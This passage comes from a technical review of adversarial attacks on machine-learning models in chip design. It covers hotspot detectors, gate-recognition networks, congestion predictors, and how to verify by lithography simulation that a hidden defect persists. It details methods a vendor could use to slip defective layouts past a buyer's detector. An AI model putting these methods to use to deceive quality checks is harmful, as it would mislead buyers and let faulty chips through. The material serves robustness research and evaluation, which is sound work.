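Yang and colleagues' group gradient method considers all the candidate changes together. The program first lists each assist feature already in the clip as a possible removal. It then scans the clip in fixed steps and draws a rectangle of random legal size at each stop. If the rectangle passes the design rules, the program adds it to the list as a possible insertion and treats it as already present when checking later rectangles. The attacker can therefore apply any subset of the listed changes without breaking a rule.

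This convenience limits which changes the attacker can make. The list holds only around 100 changes per clip, and a rectangle placed early can block a better one beside it. The attacker can't replace an existing feature with a slightly shifted copy, because the program checks new rectangles against features that the attack may later remove.

Let $S_i$ be an image that contains only the shape from change $i$, with pixels of 1 for an insertion and −1 for a removal. Each change gets a weight $\alpha_i$, which should be 1 if the attacker makes the change and 0 otherwise. Searching over all combinations of zeros and ones is impractical, so Yang's team let the weights take any value in between and look for the smallest ones that fool the detector:

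$$\min_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f\Big(x+\sum_i \alpha_i S_i\Big) < 0,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le 1$$

Here $x$ is the original clip, and $f$ is the detector's score, which is positive for a hotspot. The team originally wanted to minimise the total change in the pixels. Since the shapes don't overlap, that would mean multiplying each $\alpha_i^2$ by the shape's area. The simpler formula ignores area, so it penalises a 90-nanometre feature no more than a 40-nanometre one.

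Lagrangian relaxation then turns the condition on $f$ into a term of the objective, with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$L(\alpha,\lambda) = \sum_i \alpha_i^2 + \lambda f\Big(x+\sum_i\alpha_i S_i\Big)$$

Every change on the list already obeys the design rules, so this objective doesn't include them. The search can't get a better score by slightly violating a rule.

To keep each weight between 0 and 1, the program sets $\alpha_i = 1/(1+e^{-\beta_i})$ and adjusts $\beta_i$, which may be any number. The updates are

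$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i - \Big(2\alpha_i + \lambda\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i}\Big)\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda - f$$

In the textbook method, $\lambda$ grows for as long as the condition fails, which puts more emphasis on meeting it. Here $\lambda$ shrinks while the detector still classifies the layout as a hotspot. Yang and colleagues compensate by starting $\lambda$ at 100,000, and they acknowledge that the procedure then resembles ordinary minimisation with a penalty on large weights. $\lambda$ hardly changes, because the scores are around 1 and there are at most six updates.

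Every $\beta_i$ starts at −10, which makes every weight about 0.00005, so the first layout the network evaluates is almost the original. If the score has a constant slope of −1 for a given change, the first update adds $100{,}000 \times 0.000045 \approx 4.5$ to that change's $\beta$ and raises its weight to about 0.004. The second update adds more than 400, which brings the weight to practically 1. With a slope of −0.1, the weight takes five updates to get there. The most influential changes therefore switch on first, and the starting values largely determine how many switch on within six updates.

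Weights between 0 and 1 still describe a layout with partly transparent shapes, which no mask can contain. So when the score for the weighted layout turns negative, the program goes back to the original clip and applies whole changes one at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight, and runs the detector after each. It stops when the detector's answer flips. If it reaches the limit on the number of changes first, it returns to updating the weights. This serves the same purpose as the re-testing in the 2019 attack. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.50, then to 0.08, and then to −1.04 after the third change.

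They tested the method on four groups of 400 hotspots, with a detector trained on 34,356 clips, and ran the 2019 white-box method on the same clips for comparison. The figures are the shares of hotspots that the detector still recognised:

| Changes allowed | Group gradient method | 2019 method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.94% | 83.94% |
| 1 | 61.81% | 73.44% |
| 2 | 51.31% | 64.13% |
| 3 | 45.75% | 56.06% |

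These percentages include hotspots that the detector already missed before any change, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2019 success rates. Among the hotspots it had recognised, a single change fooled the detector in about 26% of cases with the new method and 12.5% with the old one. The 12.5% is close to the result of the original experiment, in which about 13% of the attacks on the smaller network needed only one shape.

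The new method added both removals and joint weights, so it is harder to say which of them produced the gain. When the attacker may make only one change, the weights can't help much, because trying each of the 100 or so listed changes would be certain to find the best one. Removals therefore probably account for a good part of the gain in that case, though Yang and colleagues report no run without them. With one change allowed, the new method took 11.35 seconds per clip and the older one took 7.83. The new method's running time grows little as more changes are allowed because the number of weight updates is capped, whereas the older method repeats its search for every shape.

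### What it costs to repair an illegal change

Yang and colleagues criticise the earlier 2019 attack for following pixel gradients and then making the result legal. This is a little unfair, since that attack adds up gradients only over legal positions and so also chooses among legal moves. The criticism does apply to any attack that changes pixels freely and repairs the layout afterwards.

Suppose each window has four pixels and a rule requires a shape to fill a whole window. In window A, brightening the pixels would change the detector's score by −5, −5, −5 and +6. In window B, brightening each pixel would change it by −3. An attack that ignores the rule and may alter only one window chooses A, because brightening the first three pixels lowers the score by 15, while filling B lowers it by 12. But the rule requires the fourth pixel in A to be filled too, which cuts the reduction to 9, so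 B would have been the better choice.

Choosing the best of all the legal changes can never do worse than repairing an illegal one, because every repaired layout is one of the legal choices. In practice, the list of legal changes may be incomplete or the search may miss the best one, so a good repair could do better.

*CAPTIVE*, a method that repairs illegal noise, gives an idea of the size of the loss. Afandizadeh Zargari, AshrafiAmiri and colleagues (2021), in *CAPTIVE*, used adversarial changes to protect a chip from copying. A competitor can buy a chip, strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and train a network to recognise the logic gates, the small circuits from which the rest is built. The designer wants to add shapes that make this network fail, so here the party that fools the model is the defender. The researchers built such a gate-recognition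 network for 11 types of gate in a 45-nanometre process. It reached about 99% accuracy from the metal layer alone or from the contact layer alone. (Contacts are the vertical connections between the lowest metal layer and the transistors.)

Their program first runs a standard image attack without applying the design rules. It then slides a square filter, sized for the chip process, over the noisy image and fills the square wherever noise covers more than half of it. It does not allow squares too close to an existing shape. The table gives the network's accuracy before and after this conversion, and lower accuracy is better for the designer.

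| Image attack | Metal, free noise | Metal, legal squares | Contact, free noise | Contact, legal squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (changes the most influential pixels) | 57.5% | 63.0% | 51.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepFool (moves towards the nearest class boundary) | 50.1% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 67.7% |
| Square attack (tries random squares, without gradients) | 32.7% | 38.9% | 31.9% | 46.0% |

The conversion restores 5 to 21 points of the model's accuracy. Even for the Square attack, whose noise already consists of squares, it restores 6 points on the metal layer and 14 on the contact layer. Afandizadeh Zargari and colleagues propose building the design rules into the attack as the next improvement.

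The results also depend on which network the designer uses to make the squares. The table shows results for a designer who has the competitor's exact network. When the researchers made the squares with a different network, the best attack left the original network with 59.4% accuracy on the metal layer and 71.8% on the contact layer. Squares made with the original network worked much better against two other networks, whose accuracy fell to between 30% and 43%. A competitor could also delete small, unconnected squares before running the recogniser, but the researchers didn't test this.

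The added shapes have to pass two checks before a factory can make the chip. The design rule check covers the geometry, and the layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) compares the circuit that the drawn shapes form with the one the designer intended. Afandizadeh Zargari and colleagues argue that their squares obey the design rules by construction, because the program controls each square's size and its distance from existing shapes. They name LVS as the next step but report no result from either checker, so it would be premature to call these layouts realisable. An isolated metal square probably leaves the circuit unchanged, but an added contact is riskier because contacts are meant to join two layers and design rules generally require metal to cover them.

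Later work puts more emphasis on keeping the circuit functional. In *Designing with Deception*, Fan, Koblah and Forte (2025) combine hiding parts of a circuit with disguising them as something else. They report that the circuit still works and that the camouflage resists AI-based reverse engineering.

### Tools that produce rule-clean layouts

Newer layout generators could give an attacker candidate layouts that pass the design rules, although none of those described here was built to attack a detector.

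In *DiffPattern-Flex*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separate the arrangement of the shapes from their dimensions. They extend every edge into a line across the whole layout, dividing the layout into a grid of unequal cells. A table of zeros and ones records which cells contain a shape, and two lists record the column widths and row heights. Together, these describe the layout exactly.

A diffusion model generates the table. During training, the researchers flip entries at random, step by step, until each one is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new table, they start from random entries and run the network to undo the flips. The entries are always 0 or 1, so they don't need rounding. A conventional solver then finds widths and heights that satisfy the design rules.

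Suppose one row reads 1, 0, 1, so it has two shapes with a gap between them, and the rules require every shape and gap to be at least 40 nanometres wide. In a clip 200 nanometres wide, the solver must find three widths of at least 40 that add up to 200, such as 70, 60 and 70. A row with three shapes and two gaps has only one solution, with every width at 40, and a row with four shapes and three gaps has none, because it would need at least 280 nanometres. Rules on a shape's area make the real problem harder, since they involve products of widths and heights.

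Wang and colleagues claim that 100% of their generated patterns are legal, and an earlier version, *DiffPattern* (2023), had the same rate in its own setting. Arrangements that can't fit have to be discarded, so the rate presumably counts only the layouts that the solver returns. It also covers only the rules given to the solver, which here are for spacing, width and area. Wang and colleagues argue that networks that learn rules from examples need retraining whenever the rules change and may still break many of them. An attacker who used this method would have to add a constraint that keeps the vias in place. They would also have to run the detector again on the finished layout, because the solver doesn't use the detector's output when it sets the dimensions.

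A mask can resemble real designs and still break the design rules, for example by having a gap that is one nanometre too narrow. In *An Adversarial Active Sampling-based Data Augmentation Framework for Manufacturable Chip Design*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022; a different Liu from the lead author of the 2019 attack) use a pretrained image generator to search for informative inputs to a lithography model, which then serve as extra training examples. The generator keeps these inputs close to the masks in the training data, but this does not guarantee that they pass the design rules.

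Some design tools apply the rules throughout instead of correcting the layout at the end. *CleanRoute* (2026), a program that draws the wires of analog circuits, enforces the rules as it places each connection. On 20 circuits in a 130-nanometre process, with only the rule values replaced, every layout passed both the design rule check and LVS, and the median running time was 1.4 seconds. That is an old process with comparatively simple rules. Similarly, in the mask-correction work by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a neural network generates a candidate mask, but the program applies it only by shifting edge segments already in the original mask. The result therefore has no new slivers or sharp angles and still meets the mask rules.

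For the most advanced processes, a full list of legal moves is much harder to write than under the four assist-feature rules. *SCALE* (Ho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes processes below 2 nanometres with hundreds of conditional rules, where the required distance can depend on neighbouring shapes and other layers. Commercial checkers find the violations, but engineers have to repair them.

*SCALE* uses a generator to make illegal layouts on purpose, because finished designs contain too few violations to learn from. The researchers trained a language model on 1,000 pieces of real layout, written as text, to fill in missing shapes. They then prompted it for risky arrangements, such as wires that end close to each other, and had a commercial checker label the violations. They used this data to train a second model to suggest repairs from a picture of a faulty layout. Two general coding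 agents, Claude Code and Codex, carried out the repairs with access to a design rule checker and a layout-versus-schematic (LVS) checker.

On 100 real violations, the suggestions raised Claude Code's success rate from 63% to 88% and Codex's from 85% to 97%. A repair counted only if it removed the violation, caused no new one nearby and passed LVS. Most of Claude Code's gain came from rules about how far one layer must extend around another, where it solved 32 of 39 cases with the suggestions, up from 11 without them. Ho and colleagues ran each agent once per case, so small differences between categories mean little.

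*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey of AI agents for chip design, describes such loops as editing the layout until the checker accepts it, and notes that a layout that passes is legal but not necessarily good. An attacker would have difficulty using the agents in *SCALE* because they may move, resize or delete shapes inside the region they are repairing, including the ones that fool the detector. The attacker could add the detector to the loop as a third check, but each repair could take up to 30 minutes, and every edit might change the detector's answer back.

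## Checking with a process model that the defect is still there

Some attacks change a detector's output to "no hotspot" only because they accidentally repair the layout. Of the two attacks on hotspot detectors described above, only the 2019 one came with a simulation showing how often this happened.

### How an added shape repairs a hotspot

The survey *Lithography Hotspot Detection and Mitigation in Nanometer VLSI* (2014) attributes hotspots to a pattern's interaction with its neighbours as well as to the pattern itself, and an assist feature is a new neighbour. Suppose, as a simplification, that the light at the edge of a via is a single wave with amplitude 0.50, so its intensity is $0.50^2 = 0.25$. A nearby assist feature adds a wave with amplitude 0.02. If the two waves are in step, the intensity rises to $0.52^2 \approx 0.27$, and if they are out of step, it falls to $0.48^2 \approx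 0.23$. If the intensity around the edge drops by 0.01 per nanometre, the printed edge moves about 2 nanometres, outwards in the first case and inwards in the second.

The whole tolerance in Liu's data is two nanometres, so a single legal rectangle could plausibly remove a defect or create one. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that some changed layouts had fewer defects than before, some had more, and some had the same number.

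### Repeating the simulation that gave the label

The check repeats on the changed layout the procedure that labelled the original clip, with the same four measurements per via and the same limit of 2 nanometres. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the edge placement error at point $i$ is

$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = \langle q_i - p_i,\; n_i \rangle$$

where $p_i$ is the point on the drawn edge, $q_i$ is the matching point on the printed edge, and $n_i$ is a unit arrow at right angles to the drawn edge. If the arrow points outwards, a negative error means that the via prints too small on that side.

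Suppose a via is drawn from 0 to 70 nanometres in both directions, and the simulation predicts that its sides will print at 1.2 (left), 68.9 (right), 0.9 (bottom) and 67.6 (top). The errors are −1.2, −1.1, −0.9 and −2.4, so the clip is a hotspot because of the top side alone. The attacker then adds an assist feature, and the detector's answer changes to "no hotspot". In the new simulation, the top side prints at 68.1, an error of −1.9, so the clip is no longer a hotspot. The detector's new answer is correct, even though the top side prints only half a nanometre closer to its drawn position.

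A clip may contain many vias, and the added shapes repair it only if they bring every failing point within the limit. A clip can also stay a hotspot because the attack repaired one via and made another fail. The detector is still wrong about that clip, but the attacker can no longer claim that the change did not affect how the clip prints.

The simulation has to use the same optics, exposure and resist settings as the one that produced the original labels. With other settings, even an unchanged clip might get a different label, and the tester would wrongly attribute the difference to the attack. The tester can check for this by simulating the original clip alongside the changed one and confirming that the original still comes out as a hotspot. Liu's team ran the simulation in the commercial tool Calibre, with the settings that had produced their labels.

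### How many fooled detectors were really wrong

The verified success rate is the share of attacked clips for which the detector's classification changed and the simulation still showed a hotspot. It equals the raw success rate multiplied by the share of clips with changed classifications that were still hotspots in the simulation.

| Attack | Detector | Detector fooled | Of these, still hotspots | Verified success rate |
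|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Smaller | 99.7% | 84.4% | 84% |
| White-box | Larger | 85.5% | 77.4% | 66% |
| Black-box | Smaller | 99.7% | 86.7% | 86% |
| Black-box | Larger | 93.3% | 77.9% | 73% |

So the attack had repaired between 13% and 23% of the layouts that fooled a detector. Most of the attacks survive the check, and even at the lowest figure, two out of three recognised hotspots could get past a detector. In another experiment, Liu's team ran the white-box attack on the 2,070 training hotspots that the smaller detector recognised. Simulation confirmed the defect in 1,725 of the resulting layouts, or 83%, close to the figure in the first row.

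Like the 99.7%, the 85.5% doesn't fit its sample, since 85.5% of 500 clips is 427.5. The black-box figures for the larger detector are consistent with 140 of 150 clips fooling it, 109 of which were still hotspots. For the smaller detector, 86.7% matches 130 out of 150, which would mean that the black-box attack fooled it with all 150 clips. These discrepancies should each change a verified rate by no more than a percentage point. Sampling error matters more, because with 150 clips the 73% is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, so the difference between 66% and 73% could be chance.

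For a buyer, the useful count includes all the hotspots in a layout. Out of every 100, the smaller detector misses 29 without any attack. If the vendor applies the white-box attack to the other 71, about 60 stay defective and pass, 11 now print properly, and the detector catches almost none. The buyer's detector then approves 89 defective clips, up from 29. With the larger detector, the same attack raises the number from 28 to about 76 and accidentally repairs 14 hotspots.

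*Adversarial Perturbation Attacks on ML-based CAD* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the same study, reports the same measurements in clearer terms. The 2019 preprint used "attack success rate" for any change in the detector's answer and never multiplied the two percentages. The journal version renames this the "perturbation success rate" and gives a separate "true attack success rate" of about 84%, 66%, 86% and 73%. Its abstract still gives only the 99.7% figure, but now explains that it counts changes that flip the detector's prediction. Anyone who cites that figure as the verified result will overstate it by at least 13 points.

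### Why the larger detector's clips were repaired more often

The journal version takes the lower true rates on the larger detector as a sign that it is more robust. This is partly fair, because the attack fooled that detector less often. But the share of repairs may be higher simply because the attack needed more shapes to fool it.

Suppose that each added shape has the same small chance $q$ of repairing the clip. After $k$ shapes, a share $(1-q)^k$ of the clips are still hotspots. The white-box attack added 5.3 shapes on average to clips for the smaller detector, and 84.4% of those that fooled it stayed hotspots, which gives $q \approx 3.1\%$. For the larger detector, 8.3 shapes and 77.4% give 3.0%. Both black-box attacks give 3.4%. This model is crude, since a later shape can undo an earlier repair and the averages hide how much the number of shapes varies between clips. Still, the four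 values are close, which suggests that the share of clips repaired depends on the number of shapes added and has little to do with which network the attack targeted.

Liu and colleagues also trained a network that receives 160 cosine coefficients per block instead of 32, in case the missing detail had made the smaller detector vulnerable. The white-box attack fooled the new network on every clip, with only 2.9 added shapes on average. At the estimated 3% per shape, the attack would have repaired about 8% of these layouts. Simulating them could check the estimate, but Liu and colleagues report no such simulation.

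The journal version also reports how two other networks classified the layouts that had fooled the smaller detector. None fooled the larger detector, and 10.5% fooled a third network with 13 layers. If this means that the larger detector classified them all as hotspots, it was wrong about the 78 or so that the attack had repaired. That would count against Liu and colleagues' cautious suggestion that the larger network has learned the physics better. Another problem with interpreting the 10.5% is that the 13-layer network was about as accurate as the others, so it presumably missed an unreported number of these clips before the attack altered them.

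The verified rates apply to an attacker who runs the search once and accepts the result. A vendor who owns a simulator could do better by simulating each successful layout, discarding the repaired ones and continuing the search from the next-best shape. A typical clip has about 1,600 legal placements, so many of the repaired clips probably have another solution that keeps the defect. The verified rates of 84% and 66% are therefore lower limits for this kind of attacker.

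### The missing simulation in the group gradient paper

Yang and colleagues rightly define the problem as finding the smallest rule-clean changes to a set of hotspot patterns "such that they are still hotspots" and the detector recognises as few of them as possible. But the optimisation problem they then solve leaves out the condition that the patterns must still be hotspots. It contains the size of the change, the design rules and the detector's score, and nothing in it depends on how the layout prints. The slides for the same work leave the condition out of the objective too.

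They simulated the original clips to label them but report no simulation after the attack, so their results give a raw success rate, not a verified one. At a repair rate of 3% per inserted shape, a single insertion would repair about 11 of the 354 clips that the detector reclassified when the attacker could make one change. The true number could easily differ, because the detector and data are different and this attack can also remove assist features. Removing a feature that a tool added to improve printing seems more likely to make a hotspot worse than to repair it, but confirming that would take a simulation.

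The paper's counts also disagree. The detector recognised 1,343 of the 1,600 hotspot clips before the attack and 989 after one change, so 354 went from recognised to missed, but the paper lists only 334 adversarial examples (73, 92, 78 and 91 in the four groups). The same discrepancy appears at the other limits and with the 2019 method that Yang's team ran for comparison.

| Changes allowed | Group gradient: newly missed | Group gradient: counted as adversarial | 2019 method: newly missed | 2019 method: counted as adversarial |
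|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 354 | 334 | 168 | 157 |
| 2 | 522 | 491 | 317 | 300 |
| 3 | 611 | 578 | 446 | 425 |

The paper defines an adversarial example as a hotspot clip that the network fails to identify because of a small, legal, function-preserving change. All the newly missed clips seem to qualify, but the paper counts fewer adversarial examples than that in every group, 5% to 7% fewer overall. This gap is unexplained. Simulating the changed layouts and removing clips that no longer had the defect would lower the count, but the paper mentions no such step. The share of such clips should also grow as the attacker makes more changes, while the gap stays about the same.

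In *The Dark Side*, a study of security risks in machine learning for chip design, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) generated adversarial samples from the same four groups of 400 clips. Simulating the changed clips would therefore help settle more than one set of results.

### Distance from the limit

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how close a clip is to the 2-nanometre limit. A changed layout counts as a verified success if its worst error is 2.1 nanometres, but as a repair if the error is 1.9. Neither version of Liu's study reports how the errors were distributed, so readers can't tell how many of the verified layouts would count as repairs under a slightly different limit.

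The limit is a convention. Liu and colleagues describe 2 nanometres as typical in industry. *AdaOPC* (2023), a method for correcting masks, applies an adjustable threshold at sample points along every edge. *GPU-Accelerated Inverse Lithography Towards High Quality Curvy Mask Generation* (2024) gives the threshold as "typically a few nanometers". With a limit of 3 nanometres, some of Liu's original clips would not have counted as hotspots.

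Reporting the worst error before and after the attack would be more informative. A layout whose error goes from 6.0 to 5.9 nanometres is a convincing case, since the change barely affected the printing and the defect is far over the limit. A drop from 2.4 to 2.1 is a weaker case, because the detector may have picked up a real improvement that left the error just over the limit.

### How far to trust the simulator

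The margin also has to be larger than the simulator's own error. If the simulated error is $s$ and the simulator may be off by $u$, the defect is safely there only when

$$s - u > 2$$

The size of $u$ depends on the tool. Many researchers have no licence for a commercial simulator, and the open ones vary a lot in accuracy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *TorchResist*, published an open simulator for the chemical half of the process. It starts from a map of the light intensity. Light destroys an inhibitor that keeps the resist from dissolving, so brightly lit areas dissolve faster when the developer, the liquid that washes resist away, reaches them. The simulator computes the speed as

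$$r = r_{\max}\,\frac{(a+1)(1-M)^n}{a+(1-M)^n} + r_{\min}$$

where $M$ is the fraction of inhibitor left, $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ set the range of speeds, $n$ is 5 in their experiments, and $a$ is a constant that fixes where the curve is steepest. If it is steepest at $M = 0.5$, then reducing the inhibitor from 60% to 40% raises the speed from about 19% to 65% of the maximum, ignoring the small $r_{\min}$. This steepness is what gives a printed shape a sharp edge. The simulator then works out how deep the developer gets in the available time and draws the edge where the depth crosses a threshold.

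The model has fewer than 20 adjustable parameters. The researchers fitted some of them to a fifth of the 16,472 layout tiles, using a commercial tool's output as the correct answer, and measured the edge error on the rest. They also tested two simpler resist models and two open optical models. The figures are averages over the test tiles.

| Source of the light map | Resist model | Mean edge error in a tile | Largest edge error in a tile |
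|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial tool | Fixed threshold | 1.52 nm | 4.45 nm |
| Commercial tool | Variable threshold | 1.21 nm | 3.95 nm |
| Commercial tool | TorchResist | 0.73 nm | 2.87 nm |
| FUILT (open) | TorchResist, refitted | 7.03 nm | 31.91 nm |
| ICCAD 2013 contest (open) | TorchResist, refitted | 10.62 nm | 59.98 nm |

With a commercial light map and TorchResist, a typical edge is off by 0.73 nanometres, so a simulated error of 2.5 nanometres might really be below the 2-nanometre limit. To allow for an error as large as the 2.87 nanometres in the table, the tester would need a simulated error of at least 4.87 nanometres. A tester can't confirm the defect with a fully open chain, because the chain's mean error is several times the limit. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the last two rows directly with the others, since the refitted parameters differ. Some of the gap may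 also arise because the open optical models represent different equipment, but a tester who has only those models still can't use them to confirm the defect.

Simulating the original clip and the changed clip with the same tool cancels errors that affect both equally. If the simulator predicts a via 1 nanometre too small in both clips, the difference between the two results is still right. Open tools are therefore better for estimating how much an attack changed the printing than for deciding whether a borderline clip passes.

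They are also fast. TorchResist processes a patch of 2 by 2 micrometres, the size of one of Liu's clips, in 0.04 seconds with 7-nanometre pixels and in 1.98 seconds with 1-nanometre pixels. For 500 clips, that comes to 20 seconds or about 17 minutes, not counting the optics. The results at the two resolutions differ on 0.17% of the pixels on average, nearly as much as the 0.22% by which TorchResist differs from the commercial tool. The faster setting is therefore better for a first screening than for a final decision.

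The simulator is differentiable, so if the optical model is too, a program can also compute how each mask pixel affects the printed edge. A tester could then search for shapes that lower the detector's hotspot score while keeping the worst edge error well above 2 nanometres. Liu's attack, by contrast, does not account for printing until the search is over.

Li and colleagues have released another open simulator, along with layouts based on FreePDK45, a free design kit for a 45-nanometre process. They used a commercial tool for their own measurements.

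### Focus and dose

Focus and exposure dose drift, so engineers simulate several combinations of the two, called process corners, as well as the nominal setting. Liu and colleagues explain hotspots as patterns sensitive to such variation, but they don't report varying focus or dose in their check, so their labels appear to come from a single setting.

A stricter check would call the layout $z'$ a hotspot if

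$$\max_{c}\,\max_{i}\,\big|\mathrm{EPE}_{i,c}(z')\big| > 2$$

where $c$ runs over the corners, including the nominal one. A layout that fails at the nominal setting also fails this test, so every verified success in Liu's study would remain one. Some of the "repaired" layouts might change sides. If the worst error is 1.9 nanometres at nominal focus but 2.6 when the focus drifts, the detector's "no hotspot" is wrong in any factory where the focus drifts that far. The repaired share of 13% to 23% is therefore an upper limit for these layouts.

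The usual measure of this sensitivity is the process variation band, the area between the innermost and outermost outlines that a shape prints across the corners. Li and colleagues divide this area by the length of the drawn edges to get an average width. If a 70-nanometre via prints as a square of 66 nanometres in one corner and 72 in another, the area is $72^2 - 66^2 = 828$ square nanometres, and dividing by the 280 nanometres of edge gives a band about 3 nanometres wide. In their benchmark, the average band was 7.3 nanometres wide on the polysilicon layer, which forms the transistor gates, and 5.0 on the first metal layer. Liu's vias are on a different layer and use a different process, so these widths don't apply to them directly, but the widths do show that normal drift can move an edge by more than the tolerance.

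Accuracy at the nominal setting is also a poor guide to the width of the band. Li's program tunes the recipe that the correction tool uses to reshape masks. On the polysilicon layer, it cut the average worst error from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres, while the band grew by about 2%. An attacker's rectangles could likewise leave the nominal errors unchanged but widen the band. One reason to suspect this is that an extra assist feature 40 nanometres wide is a small isolated island on the mask, and *GPU-Accelerated Inverse Lithography* warns that such islands easily cause process variation and are hard to manufacture.

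### Assist features that print

Liu's check measures errors only on the sides of vias, so it misses a hole left by an assist feature that prints by mistake. The tester could then record the clip as repaired when the chip has a new and possibly worse defect.

The size limits offer less protection when there are many added features. The attack may put up to 20 in a clip, as little as 40 nanometres apart, and light from neighbouring features can add up. Li and colleagues test separately for unwanted printing, and their program rejects any recipe that makes even one assist feature print. It also rejects masks that break the mask rules, the geometric limits for making the mask itself. Someone checking an adversarial layout could use the simulation they already have to look for printed shapes outside the vias. Unwanted printing is usually worst at a high dose, so a simulation at nominal conditions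 may not show it.

Such a hole would make the detector's "no hotspot" result wrong in practice. But it wouldn't show that the attack had hidden the original hotspot, so a tester should count these clips separately.

### Mask correction after the attack

The vendor's layout may be a hotspot under one recipe but print well under another. In Li's results, the new recipes cut the average worst error by about 13 nanometres on the polysilicon layer and about 6 on the metal layer, within ten trials per piece of layout. Both reductions are several times the 2-nanometre limit.

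In Yang and colleagues' design flow, the malicious change comes after the step that adds assist features and corrects the mask. A layout that passes the detector then goes straight to the factory. Under that assumption, the mask Liu simulates is the one that prints, so the simulation is a suitable check that the defect is still there.

If the factory later runs its own correction recipe, the tester should apply the expected correction to both the original and the changed layout and simulate the results. If both print well, the vendor has hidden a defect that would never have reached a chip. If both fail, the attack has hidden a real defect, even though none of its shapes are on the final mask.

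Some added shapes might also stand out because they are too far from any via. The tool that prepared Liu's data places assist features between 100 and 500 nanometres from a via, measured as horizontal plus vertical distance, but the attack's four rules set no maximum. A feature far from every via has little effect on how the vias print, so an attacker could add it without removing the defect. A correction tool with the 500-nanometre limit would never have put it there. Neither of Liu's papers reports whether the attack placed any features beyond that limit.

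### A control with random shapes

An experiment that adds chosen shapes should also add random ones, but neither Liu's team nor Yang's team reports doing so. For each attacked clip, the tester would insert the same number and sizes of rectangles at random legal positions, then run both the detector and the simulation.

The detector's answers would show how much of the attack's success comes from the search. These detectors misclassify more than a quarter of ordinary clips, so many hotspots presumably sit close to the decision boundary. If eight random rectangles changed the larger detector's answer on 30% of clips, the attack's 85.5% success rate against it would seem to depend less on the search and more on the detector's general instability. Nearly all of the success would be due to the search if random rectangles changed the answer on only 2%. The first result would arguably be worse for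 a buyer, because the detector would also misclassify legitimate layouts with slightly unusual assist features.

The simulation would show how often extra shapes repair a hotspot by chance. If each random rectangle also repairs about 3% of clips, the repairs in Liu's study were accidents. If random rectangles repair far fewer, the attack must have favoured shapes that improve the printing. That would reflect well on the detectors, because following their gradients would sometimes lead to real repairs.

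### Simulation and silicon

All the verified rates above are based on agreement with a simulator. Wang and colleagues also measured TorchResist's error against a commercial simulator, so their error figures don't include the difference between simulation and a real wafer. Neither Liu's team nor Yang's team reports printing an adversarial layout.

Measurements from real wafers exist for ordinary layouts. *Keeping Deep Lithography Simulators Updated* (2022) describes LithoNet, a network trained on pairs of layouts and electron-microscope images of the patterns they produced. Such a network contains information about a real process, but using it to check adversarial layouts would be risky, because it is itself a learned model and may make mistakes on arrangements that were rare in its training data. The images are more useful than the network because a tester could measure the printed edges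 in them directly.

Testing the attack on a wafer would take little space. Each clip covers 4 square micrometres, so 500 originals and their 500 changed versions would fit into about 0.004 square millimetres, plus spacing to keep neighbouring clips from affecting one another. It would be harder to get access to a production line that matches the simulated process and to a mask shop willing to leave the added rectangles exactly where the attacker put them.

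## Circuit placements and netlists: keeping routing and logic unchanged

Confirming a printing defect takes a simulator or a wafer, but at earlier stages of chip design a tester can rerun a router or prove a theorem instead. Engineers start from a netlist, which lists a circuit's cells (logic gates and other small blocks) and the wires, or nets, that connect their pins. A placement program gives each cell a position on the chip, and a router then draws the wires. A region is congested when too many wires need the same space.

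Xie and colleagues estimate that producing one complete layout of a million-gate design easily takes more than a day, so engineers train models to predict congestion from the placement alone. An attacker who moves cells to fool such a model has to leave the true congestion unchanged, while one who rewrites the netlist has to preserve its logic.

### A changed map with no placement behind it

The simplest attack changes the model's input without regard to the placement. Xie and colleagues attacked a model that predicts which squares of a grid laid over the chip will be congested. Its input is a stack of maps, each recording one quantity for every square. They ran a standard image attack on these maps, taking many small gradient steps. In their only example, the map of the clock tree (the wiring that distributes the timing signal) and the flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) kept its main pattern,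 but the predicted congestion became almost meaningless. They give no success rate.

Probably no placement could produce the changed map. Xie's team describe the original as close to binary because it mostly records whether a square contains part of the clock tree, so small gradient steps produce impossible values, as they do in a layout clip. The maps also depend on one another. Moving a flip-flop empties one spot, fills another, reroutes part of the clock tree and shifts the ends of the flip-flop's other wires, which changes several maps together, but a gradient attack sets each number separately. The paper does not recover a placement from the altered maps, so the example shows that the model is sensitive to its inputs but not that a real design could trigger the error.

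Xie and colleagues don't present it as a practical threat. They say that an outsider would struggle to alter the inputs of a model embedded this deeply in a company's design flow, and that a person can see the difference between the two maps.

### Moving cells inside their routing tiles

Holtz and Cheng (2024), in *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors*, move the cells themselves. Their method relies on routers working in two stages. Global routing divides the chip into rectangular tiles and chooses a path from tile to tile for each net, while trying not to exceed the number of wires each tile boundary can hold. Detailed routing then lays out the exact wires. If global routing depends only on which tile each cell is in, a cell can move within its tile without changing the global routes or their congestion.

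The model's inputs still change. They include a wire-density map called RUDY, which spreads each net's estimated wiring evenly over the smallest rectangle that contains its pins. For a rectangle of width $w$ and height $h$, the density is $1/w + 1/h$. If two connected pins lie on either side of a tile boundary, 0.2 tile widths apart horizontally and 0.5 vertically, the density is $5 + 2 = 7$. If each pin then moves to the far side of its tile, the two can end up 1.8 tile widths apart horizontally. The density falls to about 2.6, over a rectangle nine times as large, although the wire still crosses the same boundary once.

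Let $x_i$ be the original horizontal position of cell $i$, and let $L_i$ and $U_i$ be the edges of its tile. The attacker may choose any positions $z$ in the feasible set

$$S(x) = \Big\{\, z \;:\; \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq x_i] \le k, \;\; L_i \le z_i \le U_i \,\Big\}$$

where $k$ is 1% or 5% of the number of cells. The same limits apply to vertical positions.

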